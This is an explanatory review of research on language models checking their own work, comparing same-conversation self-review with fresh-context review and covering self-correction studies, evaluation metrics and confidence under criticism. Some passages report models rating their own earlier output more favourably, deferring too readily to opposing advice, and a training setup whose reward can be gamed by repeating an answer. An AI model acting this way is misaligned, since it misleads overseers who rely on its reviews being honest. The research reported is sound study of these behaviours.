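# Fresh-Context Review and In-Context Self-Review by Language Models

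## What it means to review in the same conversation or in a new one

A large language model is a computer program that replies by continuing text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It does this using its weights, a very large set of numbers fixed by training. People now use such models to write code, documents and data analyses, and Song (2026) points out in *When Does a Second Model Help* that the output arrives faster than people can review it. Many developers therefore use a model to review it as well.

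A language model can review its own work in two ways. In-context self-review takes place in the conversation that produced the work, with the whole conversation still in the model's context. For a fresh-context review, someone opens a new conversation with the same model, pastes in the finished work and asks the model to find faults in it. Whether the choice affects how many errors the model finds depends first on how language models process text.

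### Instances, context and turns

An instance is one run of a model on one context, and the context is all the text the model can see when it produces its next word. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* compares the context to a working memory, separate from the text used in training. The context holds the developer's standing instructions, every message so far, any files or search results a tool has fetched, and the reply in progress. Programmers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and Anthropic's recent Claude models accept up to a million. Two instances of one model have identical weights and differ only in their context and in the random sampling used to pick each word.

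Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which other programs reach Claude as stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one request to the next. To get a second reply, the program has to send the whole conversation again. In the guide's example, a greeting takes up 12 input tokens, and the follow-up request, which contains the greeting, the model's answer and a new question, takes up 30. OpenAI also describes requests to its models as "independent and stateless". Anthropic is testing a feature that stores the conversation on its own servers, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request. A new conversation therefore uses the same weights but has no access to the previous one unless somebody copies text across.

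Each message in a request has a role that marks it as coming from the user or from the model, which the interface calls the "assistant". The sender assigns the role and can label a message falsely. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. Experimenters rely on this. For example, they can write a faulty calculation themselves, put it in the assistant's turn in one request and in the user's turn in another, and compare how the model responds.

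### What changes when the review moves to a new instance

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to take the finished piece out of the conversation, discard the rest, and give the piece to a new session with a standard request for review. This changes four things.

A fresh reviewer does not see the reasoning trace, the long intermediate working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. How much of the trace an in-context reviewer sees depends on the system. Anthropic's interface keeps earlier traces in the context by default on its newer models and strips them on older ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide to the GPT-5.5 generation, the trace is discarded between the steps of a conversation, except while the model is in the middle of using tools. An experiment cannot measure the effect of removing the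 trace on a system that already discards it within the same conversation. A programmer also cannot easily carry a trace over into a new conversation, because on Anthropic's latest models, according to its *Preserved thinking*, each block of reasoning works only after the exact messages that originally preceded it.

In a new conversation, the work also moves from an assistant turn, which implies that the model wrote it (implicit attribution), to a user turn. Position alone can affect the review, since *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rate the same action more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn. A prompt can also state who produced the work (explicit attribution). Song's fresh reviewers received no such statement.

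Reviewing in a new conversation makes the input much shorter. Song puts a typical working session at 50,000 tokens or more and the finished piece at 5,000 or fewer. Anthropic warns that accuracy falls as a context grows.

Finally, a new instance may not have the original instructions. This is separate from whether it has the conversation, because a programmer can easily give it the request along with the work. Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help*, acknowledges that comparing same-session review with review of the bare work changes both the conversation and the instructions, so either could explain a difference in results. A new conversation doesn't change the weights, so any gaps left by the training of the model that wrote the work remain.

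### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

"Self-correction" involves noticing that something is wrong, finding the mistake, and fixing it, and a model can be good at one of these and bad at another. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) was an early paper that separated these abilities. The models of the time struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases, but did much better on the tasks once the researchers told them where the mistake was.

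A model's ability to detect errors can also differ from its ability to correct them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three models 500 of the harder problems from a set of school arithmetic questions and tested both abilities on the 346 wrong solutions. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet when asked to check and correct them it reached the right answer in 29% of cases. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and corrected 27%. Li suggests that a model can correct an answer by solving the problem again, without identifying the mistake. The detection figures have two limitations. The detection prompt referred to "this solution" and the correction prompt to "your previous solution", so only the correction prompt attributed the solution to the model. Li also tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have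 scored 100%.

False alarms matter a great deal in practice because they can lead to changes in something that was already correct. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Models that had written their reasoning as a series of separate steps pointed to the first wrong step or an earlier one in 60 to 80% of cases, compared with 30 to 45% for ordinary running text. The verdict of three stronger models determined which step counted as the first error. Restarting from a point before that error was two to four times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting after it.

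The main weakness was in noticing errors. A single self-check flagged 68% of the wrong answers but also about a third of the right ones, and the loop of checking and rewriting made 10.9% of the right answers wrong while correcting 6.2% of the wrong ones. When nine checks had to agree before any rewriting, false alarms fell to about one in twenty, but the checks caught only 35% of the wrong answers, and the loop still broke more answers than it fixed. These models are far weaker than the best current ones, and the rates have probably changed since. Any reviewer faces this trade-off between missed errors and false alarms, which is the reason for using more than one measure.

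### Precision, recall, F1 and AUROC

Suppose a reviewer looks at seven changes to a program, three of them faulty. It rates each from 1 to 10 and rejects everything rated 5 or lower. The four sound changes get 9, 8, 4 and 3, and the faulty ones get 7, 5 and 1. The reviewer rejects four changes, two of which are faulty.

Precision is the share of reported errors that are real, here two of four. Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer reported, here two of three. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is closer to the lower figure, so a reviewer cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the one case it is sure of.

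AUROC measures how well the ratings rank items, regardless of the cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen good item has a higher rating than a randomly chosen bad one. The example contains twelve such pairs (four sound changes times three faulty ones), and the sound change has the higher rating in eight of them, which gives 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

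Now let the same reviewer become one point kinder to everything:

| | Sound changes | Faulty changes | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 9, 8, 4, 3 | 7, 5, 1 | 50% | 67% | 57% | 0.67 |
| One point kinder | 10, 9, 5, 4 | 8, 6, 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.67 |

The ranking stays the same, so AUROC does too, but one more faulty change passes the cut-off, which halves recall. A reviewer can be lenient without being worse at telling good changes from bad ones, and only some measures reflect that leniency.

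All of them also depend on the answer key. In Song's experiments, the key for each piece of work consists of five planted errors, so reporting a genuine sixth error lowers a reviewer's precision.

### Why extra information should not hurt

A fresh-context reviewer has less information than the instance that did the work. If it still finds more errors, that needs explaining, because according to a well-known argument in decision theory, free information never makes an ideal reasoner expect to do worse.

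The argument answers a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, retold in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024). Ayer imagined a bet on a horse called Eclipse. We could estimate the probability that Eclipse wins from the news that the champion jockey will ride, or from that news together with many other relevant facts. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why we should prefer the second. I. J. Good replied in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had each reached similar results earlier. Good compared two plans for someone who must choose among several acts and could first make an observation at no cost.

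1. Choose now. Work out the average payoff of each act over everything that might be the case, and take the act with the highest. The plan is worth the largest of these averages.
2. Look first. For each thing the observation might show, take the act that is best in light of it. The plan is worth the average of these best payoffs, each weighted by the probability of that observation.
3. Compare. Someone who looks is still free to pick, whatever turns up, the act they would have picked blind, and would then do exactly as well as under the first plan. Picking the best act each time can only match that or beat it.

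In symbols, with $P(E_k)$ the probability of observing $E_k$ and $U(A_j \mid E_k)$ the expected payoff of act $A_j$ once $E_k$ is known:

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j U(A_j \mid E_k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,U(A_j \mid E_k)$$

The two sides are equal when a single act is best whatever the observation shows.

Suppose a reviewer must approve or reject each of 100 changes, of which 70 are sound and 30 faulty. Approving a sound change earns 10 points, approving a faulty one loses 20 points, and rejecting earns nothing. Without further information, the reviewer does best to approve everything, which yields 700 − 600 = 100 points, or 1 per change. Now suppose the reviewer can read the conversation history, where the author admitted to skipping a test in 20 of the faulty cases and 10 of the sound ones. Approving those 30 changes would yield 100 − 400 = −300 points, so the reviewer rejects them and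 approves the other 70, which yields 600 − 200 = 400 points, or 4 per change across all 100. If the admission were equally common among sound and faulty changes, the reviewer would still approve everything and average 1 point per change.

The guarantee holds in expectation. In the example, the admission leads the reviewer to reject ten sound changes, but reading is still the better policy. Good also extended the argument to evidence a person already holds, by treating the evidence as a record and consulting it as an observation. A conversation history is a record of this kind.

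The argument assumes that the reasoner revises beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the act with the highest expected value, and that the information does not itself change what the acts are worth. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that the theorem fails as a general claim even for reasoners who meet the first two conditions. In one case, a reader who learns the villain's name before choosing between a crime novel and a biography loses the pleasure of the novel. In other cases, a predictor has arranged the payoffs according to whether the chooser will look at the information. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, describes the received view among Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, that the purported exceptions are not real ones because each involves a hidden drawback to learning. The dispute hardly affects code review, because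 whether the code has a bug does not depend on whether the reviewer has read the conversation.

So if withholding the history helps a model, the cause must be how the model uses the history. Reading the history may itself lower accuracy, as long contexts can. Or the model may give the history the wrong weight, for example by treating its earlier reasoning as settled when an ideal reasoner would allow for the chance that it is wrong. Good's proof measures value by the reasoner's own probabilities, so it guarantees nothing about actual results when those probabilities are badly off.

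The conversation history can still contain information that a reviewer needs. Suppose a user explained early on that a partner's old system accepts only two-digit years, so the model wrote code that cuts the century off every date. A fresh reviewer has no way to know the reason and will probably report a bug, which lowers its precision. If it has permission to edit, it may change the code to produce dates that the partner's system rejects. Missing history can also lower recall. If the user asked for a limit of 50 requests a minute and the code allows 500, only a reviewer with the request can catch the error, because nothing in the code looks wrong.

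Song's cross-context experiment offers a little evidence of this loss. Some of the planted errors concerned whether the work suited its intended setting. Reviewers with the whole conversation caught 18% of these and reviewers with only the work caught 13%, but Song did not test whether the difference was significant. New instances given both the work and the original request caught only 9%, so if the difference is real, a missing request does not explain it.

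## Early tests of a second look, in the same conversation and apart from it

In 2023 several research groups reported that language models gave better answers when prompted to criticise and revise their first attempt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, re-examined some of these reports and traced the gains to how the earlier researchers ran their tests. They focused on what they call intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answer without outside help such as test results, a search engine or a person's comments.

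### Reviewing an answer in the conversation that produced it

Each trial was a single conversation. The model answered a question, then received the prompt "review your previous answer and find problems with your answer". A third prompt asked it to improve the answer based on those problems. A second round repeated the last two prompts.

The questions came from three datasets. GSM8K has 1,319 school arithmetic word problems, and CommonSenseQA has 1,221 everyday questions with five options each. The 100 HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one source, which the models had to recall from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all the questions in the three datasets. To save money, the other models answered a random 200 from each of the first two. The last column of the table gives the results when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

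| Model and questions | First answer (% right) | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
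| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2 70B, CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the answer key, no model did better after reviewing its work. Some losses were small, such as GPT-4's drop from 95.5% to 91.5% on arithmetic, which amounts to eight questions out of 200. But GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on CommonSenseQA over two rounds, so it must have gone from right to wrong on at least 34% of the questions, nearly half of those it had first got right. On arithmetic, GPT-3.5 kept its original answer 74.7% of the time, and when it changed its answer, it more often changed a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

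One of the spoiled answers was to a question about how much a man spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and they cost $5 for four. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, then claimed to find a mistake and changed the total to $37.50. In another case, the model had correctly answered that a thrust from a sharp sword would cause a puncture wound. On review it reasoned that fencing swords are usually blunt and changed its answer to "competition".

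A prompt that asks for problems implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, including one that told the model to assume the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". The wording changed how much accuracy the models lost, but none of the three raised it. The smallest drop was GPT-4 Turbo's on arithmetic, from 91.5% before review to 91% after.

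The earlier gains had come from the answer key. RCI and Reflexion, two of the methods that Huang and colleagues re-examined, stopped revising as soon as the answer matched the correct one. Correct answers were therefore never revised, while wrong ones got another try, so accuracy could not fall. GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on CommonSenseQA before revision and 89.7% after revising with the answer key, a gain of about 14 points. If each wrong answer had instead been replaced with a random option not yet tried, accuracy would have risen to about 82% after one round and 88% after two, a gain of about 12 points.

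Some of the gain from a third method, Self-Refine, came from a weak first prompt. One task was to write text containing 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly state that all the words had to appear, but the review prompt had the model identify missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt, the model's first answers included 81.8% of the words, and Self-Refine's review then lowered this to 75.1%.

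Huang and colleagues also asked whether review was a good use of the extra computation. In a method called multi-agent debate, three instances of GPT-3.5 answered the arithmetic problems, read one another's answers and revised their own. After two rounds and nine responses, they were right 83.0% of the time. A majority vote among nine instances that worked separately was right 88.2% of the time. This is some evidence for keeping instances apart, although voting is different from review. The study did not have a new instance review a model's answer, so its main result concerns only in-context self-review.

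### Claims that a new session rejects

A model can also justify an answer with a claim that it would reject if asked about it separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this with 1,500 yes/no questions in three equal groups. They asked models whether a number was prime (it always was), whether any US senator had both represented a given state and attended a given college (none had), and whether a list of flights connected two cities (it never did). A wrong answer usually comes with a specific false claim that is easy to check, such as a supposed factor of a prime number.

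GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%. Both opened more than 95% of their replies with "yes" or "no", before showing any working. That word stayed in the context, and the model then wrote an explanation that fitted it. One reply said that 9,791 is not prime because it equals 13 × 751, but that product is 9,763.

Zhang and colleagues took the false claim out of each wrong reply, opened a new session with the same model, and asked about the claim alone, for example whether 9,791 is divisible by 13. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims and ChatGPT about two-thirds, though ChatGPT rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors. They call the pattern hallucination snowballing, because an early mistake leads to further mistakes that the model would not otherwise make.

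In these cases the model had the knowledge to avoid the false claim. But the experiment is not quite a test of fresh-context review, because the new session never saw the original answer and someone had already picked out the one claim worth checking. All the claims were false, so the experiment, like Li's detection test, could not measure false alarms.

Most of the errors disappeared when the prompt added "Let's think step by step", which led the models to write out their working before answering. GPT-4's error rate fell from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. Snowballing persisted in the remaining errors. In 55 of the 58 questions GPT-4 still got wrong, it made a claim that it rejected in a new session. Today's reasoning models write out their working first without being told to, so they are less likely to commit to an answer in the first word, but they can still build on a mistake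 in their working.

### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned separate questioning into a procedure. It has four steps, all of which use the same model:

1. Write a draft answer.
2. Read the draft and write questions that would check its facts.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Rewrite the draft in light of the answers.

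Asked for politicians born in New York, for example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in its list. The answer to the checking question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" was Chicago, and the final list left her out.

The variants differ mainly in what the model can see at the third step. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers them in a single prompt, with the draft in view. In the two-step version, it answers them in a second prompt that contains only the questions. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt, so the answers cannot influence one another either. In a fourth version, factor+revise, the model uses an additional prompt to compare each answer with the draft and mark any contradictions before rewriting.

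The researchers tested the variants on Llama 65B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and guided it with worked examples. Two tasks asked for lists, scored by precision, and one asked questions with several short answers, scored by F1. The last asked for short biographies, scored out of 100 by how many of the stated facts were supported by reference text.

| Task | Draft only | Joint | Two-step | Factored | Factor+revise |
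|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace (precision) | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Harder lists from Wikipedia categories (precision) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Questions with several answers (F1) | 0.39 | 0.46 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Biographies (factual score) | 55.9 | 60.8 | – | 63.7 | 71.4 |

On every task, the model did better when it answered the checking questions without seeing the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues attribute this to models' tendency to repeat what is in their context. The differences are modest, though, and the two list tasks had only 56 and 55 questions, so the ordering of the two-step and factored versions means little.

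Hiding the draft also accounts for only part of the gain. In the biographies, checking with the draft in view added 4.9 points, hiding it added another 2.9, and explicitly comparing the recalled facts with the draft added 7.7 more. The best version of Chain-of-Verification therefore hides the draft while the model recalls the facts and shows it again while the model looks for contradictions.

Some of the improvement in precision came from cutting items from the answers. In the first task, wrong names per list fell from 2.95 to 0.68, but right names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. On the questions with several answers, recall also rose, from 0.38 to 0.46, so there the method did more than delete doubtful items.

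The model also answered narrow questions more accurately. Only about 17% of the names in its first lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. On the harder lists, factored checking was slightly more precise with open questions, such as where someone was born (0.22), than with yes/no questions that already contained the claim (0.19). In examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with whatever a yes/no question stated. In the snowballing experiment, however, models mostly answered "no" to yes/no questions about their own false claims, so the bias towards agreement probably varies with the subject and the wording.

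### The case against the early successes

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed the research up to May 2024 and found that much of it had the flaws Huang and colleagues had described. They argue that a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give with the information its reviewer will have. Reflexion did not meet this standard because its feedback came from a comparison with the right answer. Self-Refine did not meet it because some of the worked examples in its first prompts had wrong labels, while its review prompts had correct ones. Research on making harmful text harmless often fell short because the first prompt did not ask the model to avoid harm.

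After setting such studies aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which prompting alone led a model to correct itself on general tasks. They accepted some exceptions for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. One is Chain-of-Verification, where a list of names can be split into separate facts. Another is the puzzle of making 24 from four given numbers, where a proposed solution can be checked by doing the arithmetic. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the result of running a program.

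The survey identifies feedback as the bottleneck because, as Tyen and colleagues had shown, models were worse at finding mistakes than at fixing them. However, it groups studies by where the feedback comes from, not by whether the reviewer sees the draft, so it puts Chain-of-Verification in the same category as methods that keep the first answer in view throughout.

Liangming Pan, who wrote another survey of the field, suspects that models favour their own output. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, a news feature in Communications of the ACM, Pan describes tests of six models on translation, text generation and mathematics. All six showed this self-bias, which "becomes stronger and stronger as you do more rounds of self-correction". Revision often improved an answer's wording but not its substance. Larger models were less biased and better at fixing their mistakes.

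### Training a model to correct itself

Training might help where prompting is not enough. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, started from Gemini 1.5 Flash, which solved 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems on its first attempt. When they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked for a corrected version, accuracy fell to 41.4%. The model had corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all the problems and changed right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%.

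Training the model on examples of successful corrections worked poorly. After training on its own successful revisions, its accuracy still dropped from 55.4% on the first attempt to 41.2% on the second. When the training data also included examples in which both attempts were right, the model learned to leave almost all its answers unchanged. Another version, trained on wrong solutions paired with right ones, got better at correcting a stored set of first attempts as training went on, but worse at correcting its own.

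The same gap appeared in programming. Training on pairs raised the model's success rate from 47.3% to 59.8% when it repaired faulty programs written by a different model, but its accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3% when it revised its own programs. Learning to fix another model's errors did not make it better at fixing its own, which is a reason for caution about any test that relies only on planted mistakes.

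Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. Plain reinforcement learning has an easy way out here, since the model can earn the reward by improving its first answer and then repeating it. SCoRe blocks this in two stages. The first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to what the original model would have written. The second trains both attempts together and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

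$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

$r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Correcting a wrong answer adds $\alpha$ to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts $\alpha$, and repeating an answer adds nothing.

The trained model's accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. Reviewing had lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points, so the gain of 4.4 points was an improvement of 15.6. Nearly all of that improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which happened on 1.4% of the problems, down from 15.8%. The share of problems where the model corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. SCoRe improved correction more in programming, where the trained model's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts. It corrected wrong answers on 15.2% of the problems,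 compared with 7.9% for the original model.

The SCoRe evaluation also compared revision fairly with independent sampling by allowing each method 32 solutions per mathematics problem. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions gained 7.4 points over a single solution, while using 16 first attempts and 16 revisions gained 10.5.

### Which tasks benefit

Later work mostly supports the view that the benefit depends on the task and the method. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared correction methods on seven sets of questions, averaging results over several models. RCI, the source of the review prompts that Huang and colleagues used for arithmetic and common sense, raised accuracy on three sets and lowered it on four. Chain-of-Verification raised it on six. Each set had only about 100 questions, so the small changes may be noise.

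Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, chose tasks where they expected a second look to help. The clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the solver must set each variable in a formula to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only requires reading the clauses one by one. The least clear case is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from which the researchers used 200 in multiple-choice form. The "spoiled" columns give the share of all questions where a right answer became wrong.

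| Model | SAT, before and after review (% right) | Spoiled (%) | Humanity's Last Exam, before and after review (% right) | Spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 2.1 | 9.5 → 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 0.0 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 0.4 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 0.4 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 8.5 |
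| Gemini Pro (3 for SAT, 2.5 for the exam) | 97.0 → 100 | 0.0 | 34.2 → 35.4 | 9.3 |

On SAT, the models corrected many wrong answers and made almost no right ones wrong. On the exam, the net gains were small, but many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Claude Haiku 4.5 first got 11% of the questions right, and after review it kept only 2.5 of those 11 percentage points. It made up the difference with questions it had first got wrong. That looks more like answering again from scratch than checking.

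A third collection, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, has 23 kinds of reasoning task. Stav and colleagues asked two other models to rate how easy each kind is to verify and how much reasoning it takes. Review tended to help more on tasks with higher ratings, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings match exactly.) Review raised scores by 16 points on logic-grid puzzles and lowered them by 4 on movie recommendations. The pattern is less reliable for individual models, and ease of verification predicted very little for Gemini 3 Pro.

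A model can also revise too readily. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to a set of target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

Stav and colleagues present these results as intrinsic self-correction, but their setup differs from the 2023 one in ways that could matter as much as the choice of task. Huang and colleagues kept a running conversation and referred to "your previous answer". The SAT review prompt instead gives the model the role of a strict, sceptical verifier and presents the problem with a "proposed solution" whose author it does not name. This resembles a fresh-context review with the original question attached. The prompt also includes an instruction to check the clauses one by one, which the first prompt lacked, so some of the gain may come from better instructions. The paper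 also does not compare review with simply taking more independent answers, which did better than review in the 2023 work.

### How far the 2023 verdict holds for reasoning models

A second look no longer consistently lowers accuracy for the stronger models in these tests. Gemini 3 Pro gained 3 points on SAT and between 1 and 1.5 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, whereas GPT-4 had lost accuracy on much easier material. The gains are small partly because Gemini 3 Pro was already right most of the time. Huang and colleagues' claim that models cannot properly judge their own reasoning has held up better than their prediction that accuracy would fall. On the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its answers from wrong to right on 10.6% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%, abandoning more than a quarter of its right answers. The evidence also doesn't cover the newest models. Google withdrew the preview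 version of Gemini 3 Pro while Stav and colleagues were still running their experiments.

Reasoning models already do some checking before they answer, so a separate review has less to add. Tie and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, which they count as a reasoning model, stayed close to its starting accuracy with every correction method they applied. But QwQ, another reasoning model, improved on most question sets.

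Reasoning models' built-in checking may do little. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point in the reasoning where the model reached an answer. More than 90% of the rechecks after a model's first answer ended with the same answer. Some of those answers were right, and a good checker should confirm them, so the change in accuracy is a better measure. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the total and raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%.

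Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on solutions with different amounts of rechecking. More rechecking in the training examples raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, so the models had become hardly any better at catching their mistakes.

In *RiddleBench* (2025), a puzzle benchmark, the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged flawed reasoning in 44.1% of trials when the reasoning came from another model and in 17.3% when it was its own. The two sets contained different mistakes, however, and a model may find its own mistakes the hardest to see, whoever appears to have written them. Research on the self-correction blind spot, such as *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), avoids this problem by placing the same error in the user's message and in the model's own reply.

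## Showing a model its first answer, or hiding it

Another way to test how a model's first answer affects its second is to hide the first before asking again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues at Google DeepMind and University College London did this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025). A model answered a question, received advice and answered again. In half the trials it could see its first answer, and in the other half it saw "xx" instead. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google.

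### One trial

The first prompt asked for the latitude of Ban Pa Sak and offered two options, (a) 16.8 and (b) 25.3. The researchers made each wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true latitude, so the right answer must be 16.8. In their example, the model answered (b).

They also measured the model's confidence in its answer from the scores it assigned to "a" and "b" as possible next words. They converted the scores to probabilities and rescaled them so that answers given with, say, 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. This measurement adds no text to the conversation, whereas people tend to remember both their choice and how sure they said they were.

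The second prompt repeated the question and the model's reply, which either showed its first answer ("My answer is b") or hid it ("My answer is xx"). A new user message then stated that another language model, trained on the same data and known to be, for example, 70% accurate, had answered a, and that Gemma could change its answer. The fictional adviser's answer opposed the first answer, agreed with it, or was a neutral "xx", and its stated accuracy was set at one of six levels from 50% (chance) to 100%. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations.

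### How often the answer changed

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of trials when that answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. The hidden-answer figure for neutral advice is inferred from the averages.

| Advice | Changed, first answer hidden (%) | Changed, first answer shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| Neutral | about 12 | 0 |
| Agreeing | near 0 | 0 |
| Average | 32.5 | 13.1 |

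Neutral advice gave the model no new information. When its first answer was hidden, the model still changed it about one time in eight, because random sampling and small differences in the prompt can change the answer when the options are close. When it could see its first answer, it never changed it. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology for people's tendency to rate an option more highly once they have chosen it.

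The bias also affected confidence scores. Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer was not new evidence. Gemma otherwise responded sensibly, changing its answer more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher and less often when its initial confidence was higher.

### Comparison with an ideal observer

To judge whether the model moved too far or not far enough, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal Bayesian observer, a calculation that combines the first confidence with the advice by the rules of probability. If the model's confidence in its first answer is $p$ and an adviser with accuracy $a$ picks the other option, confidence in the first answer should become

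$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.8 and the adviser is 70% accurate. Opposing advice should lower confidence to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63, so the observer keeps its answer. Agreeing advice should raise confidence to 0.90.

With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as the ideal in response to opposing advice, but only 1.095 times as far in response to agreeing advice. In the example, a fall 2.58 times the ideal size would take confidence from 0.8 to 0.37, and the model would switch answers. With the answer visible, confidence still moved 2.0 times as far as the ideal in response to opposing advice, after the researchers subtracted the boost that comes from seeing the answer.

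The formula also implies that an ideal observer switches only when its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. For advisers described as 50%, 60% and 70% accurate, it should switch below 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. Gemma switched more often than not until its confidence reached 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96, so it gave up answers it was fairly sure of even when the adviser was described as right only half the time.

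Gemma's overreaction to disagreement may be partly justified, because the formula applies the adviser's average accuracy to every question. A second model trained on the same data would probably do better on the easy questions, where Gemma was also confident, so its disagreement there should count for more. But its agreement there should then count for more too, and Gemma gave agreement almost exactly the ideal weight. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, though they add that deference alone would not explain why only disagreement had too large an effect.

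The next table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal. Positive numbers mean overconfidence.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agreeing | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Opposing | −0.30 | +0.09 |

Hiding the first answer removed the model's overconfidence when the advice was neutral. When the advice was opposing, hiding the answer left the model much further from the ideal, because the confidence boost from seeing it had been offsetting the model's overreaction to criticism. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o were also closer to the ideal under opposing advice when they could see their first answers.

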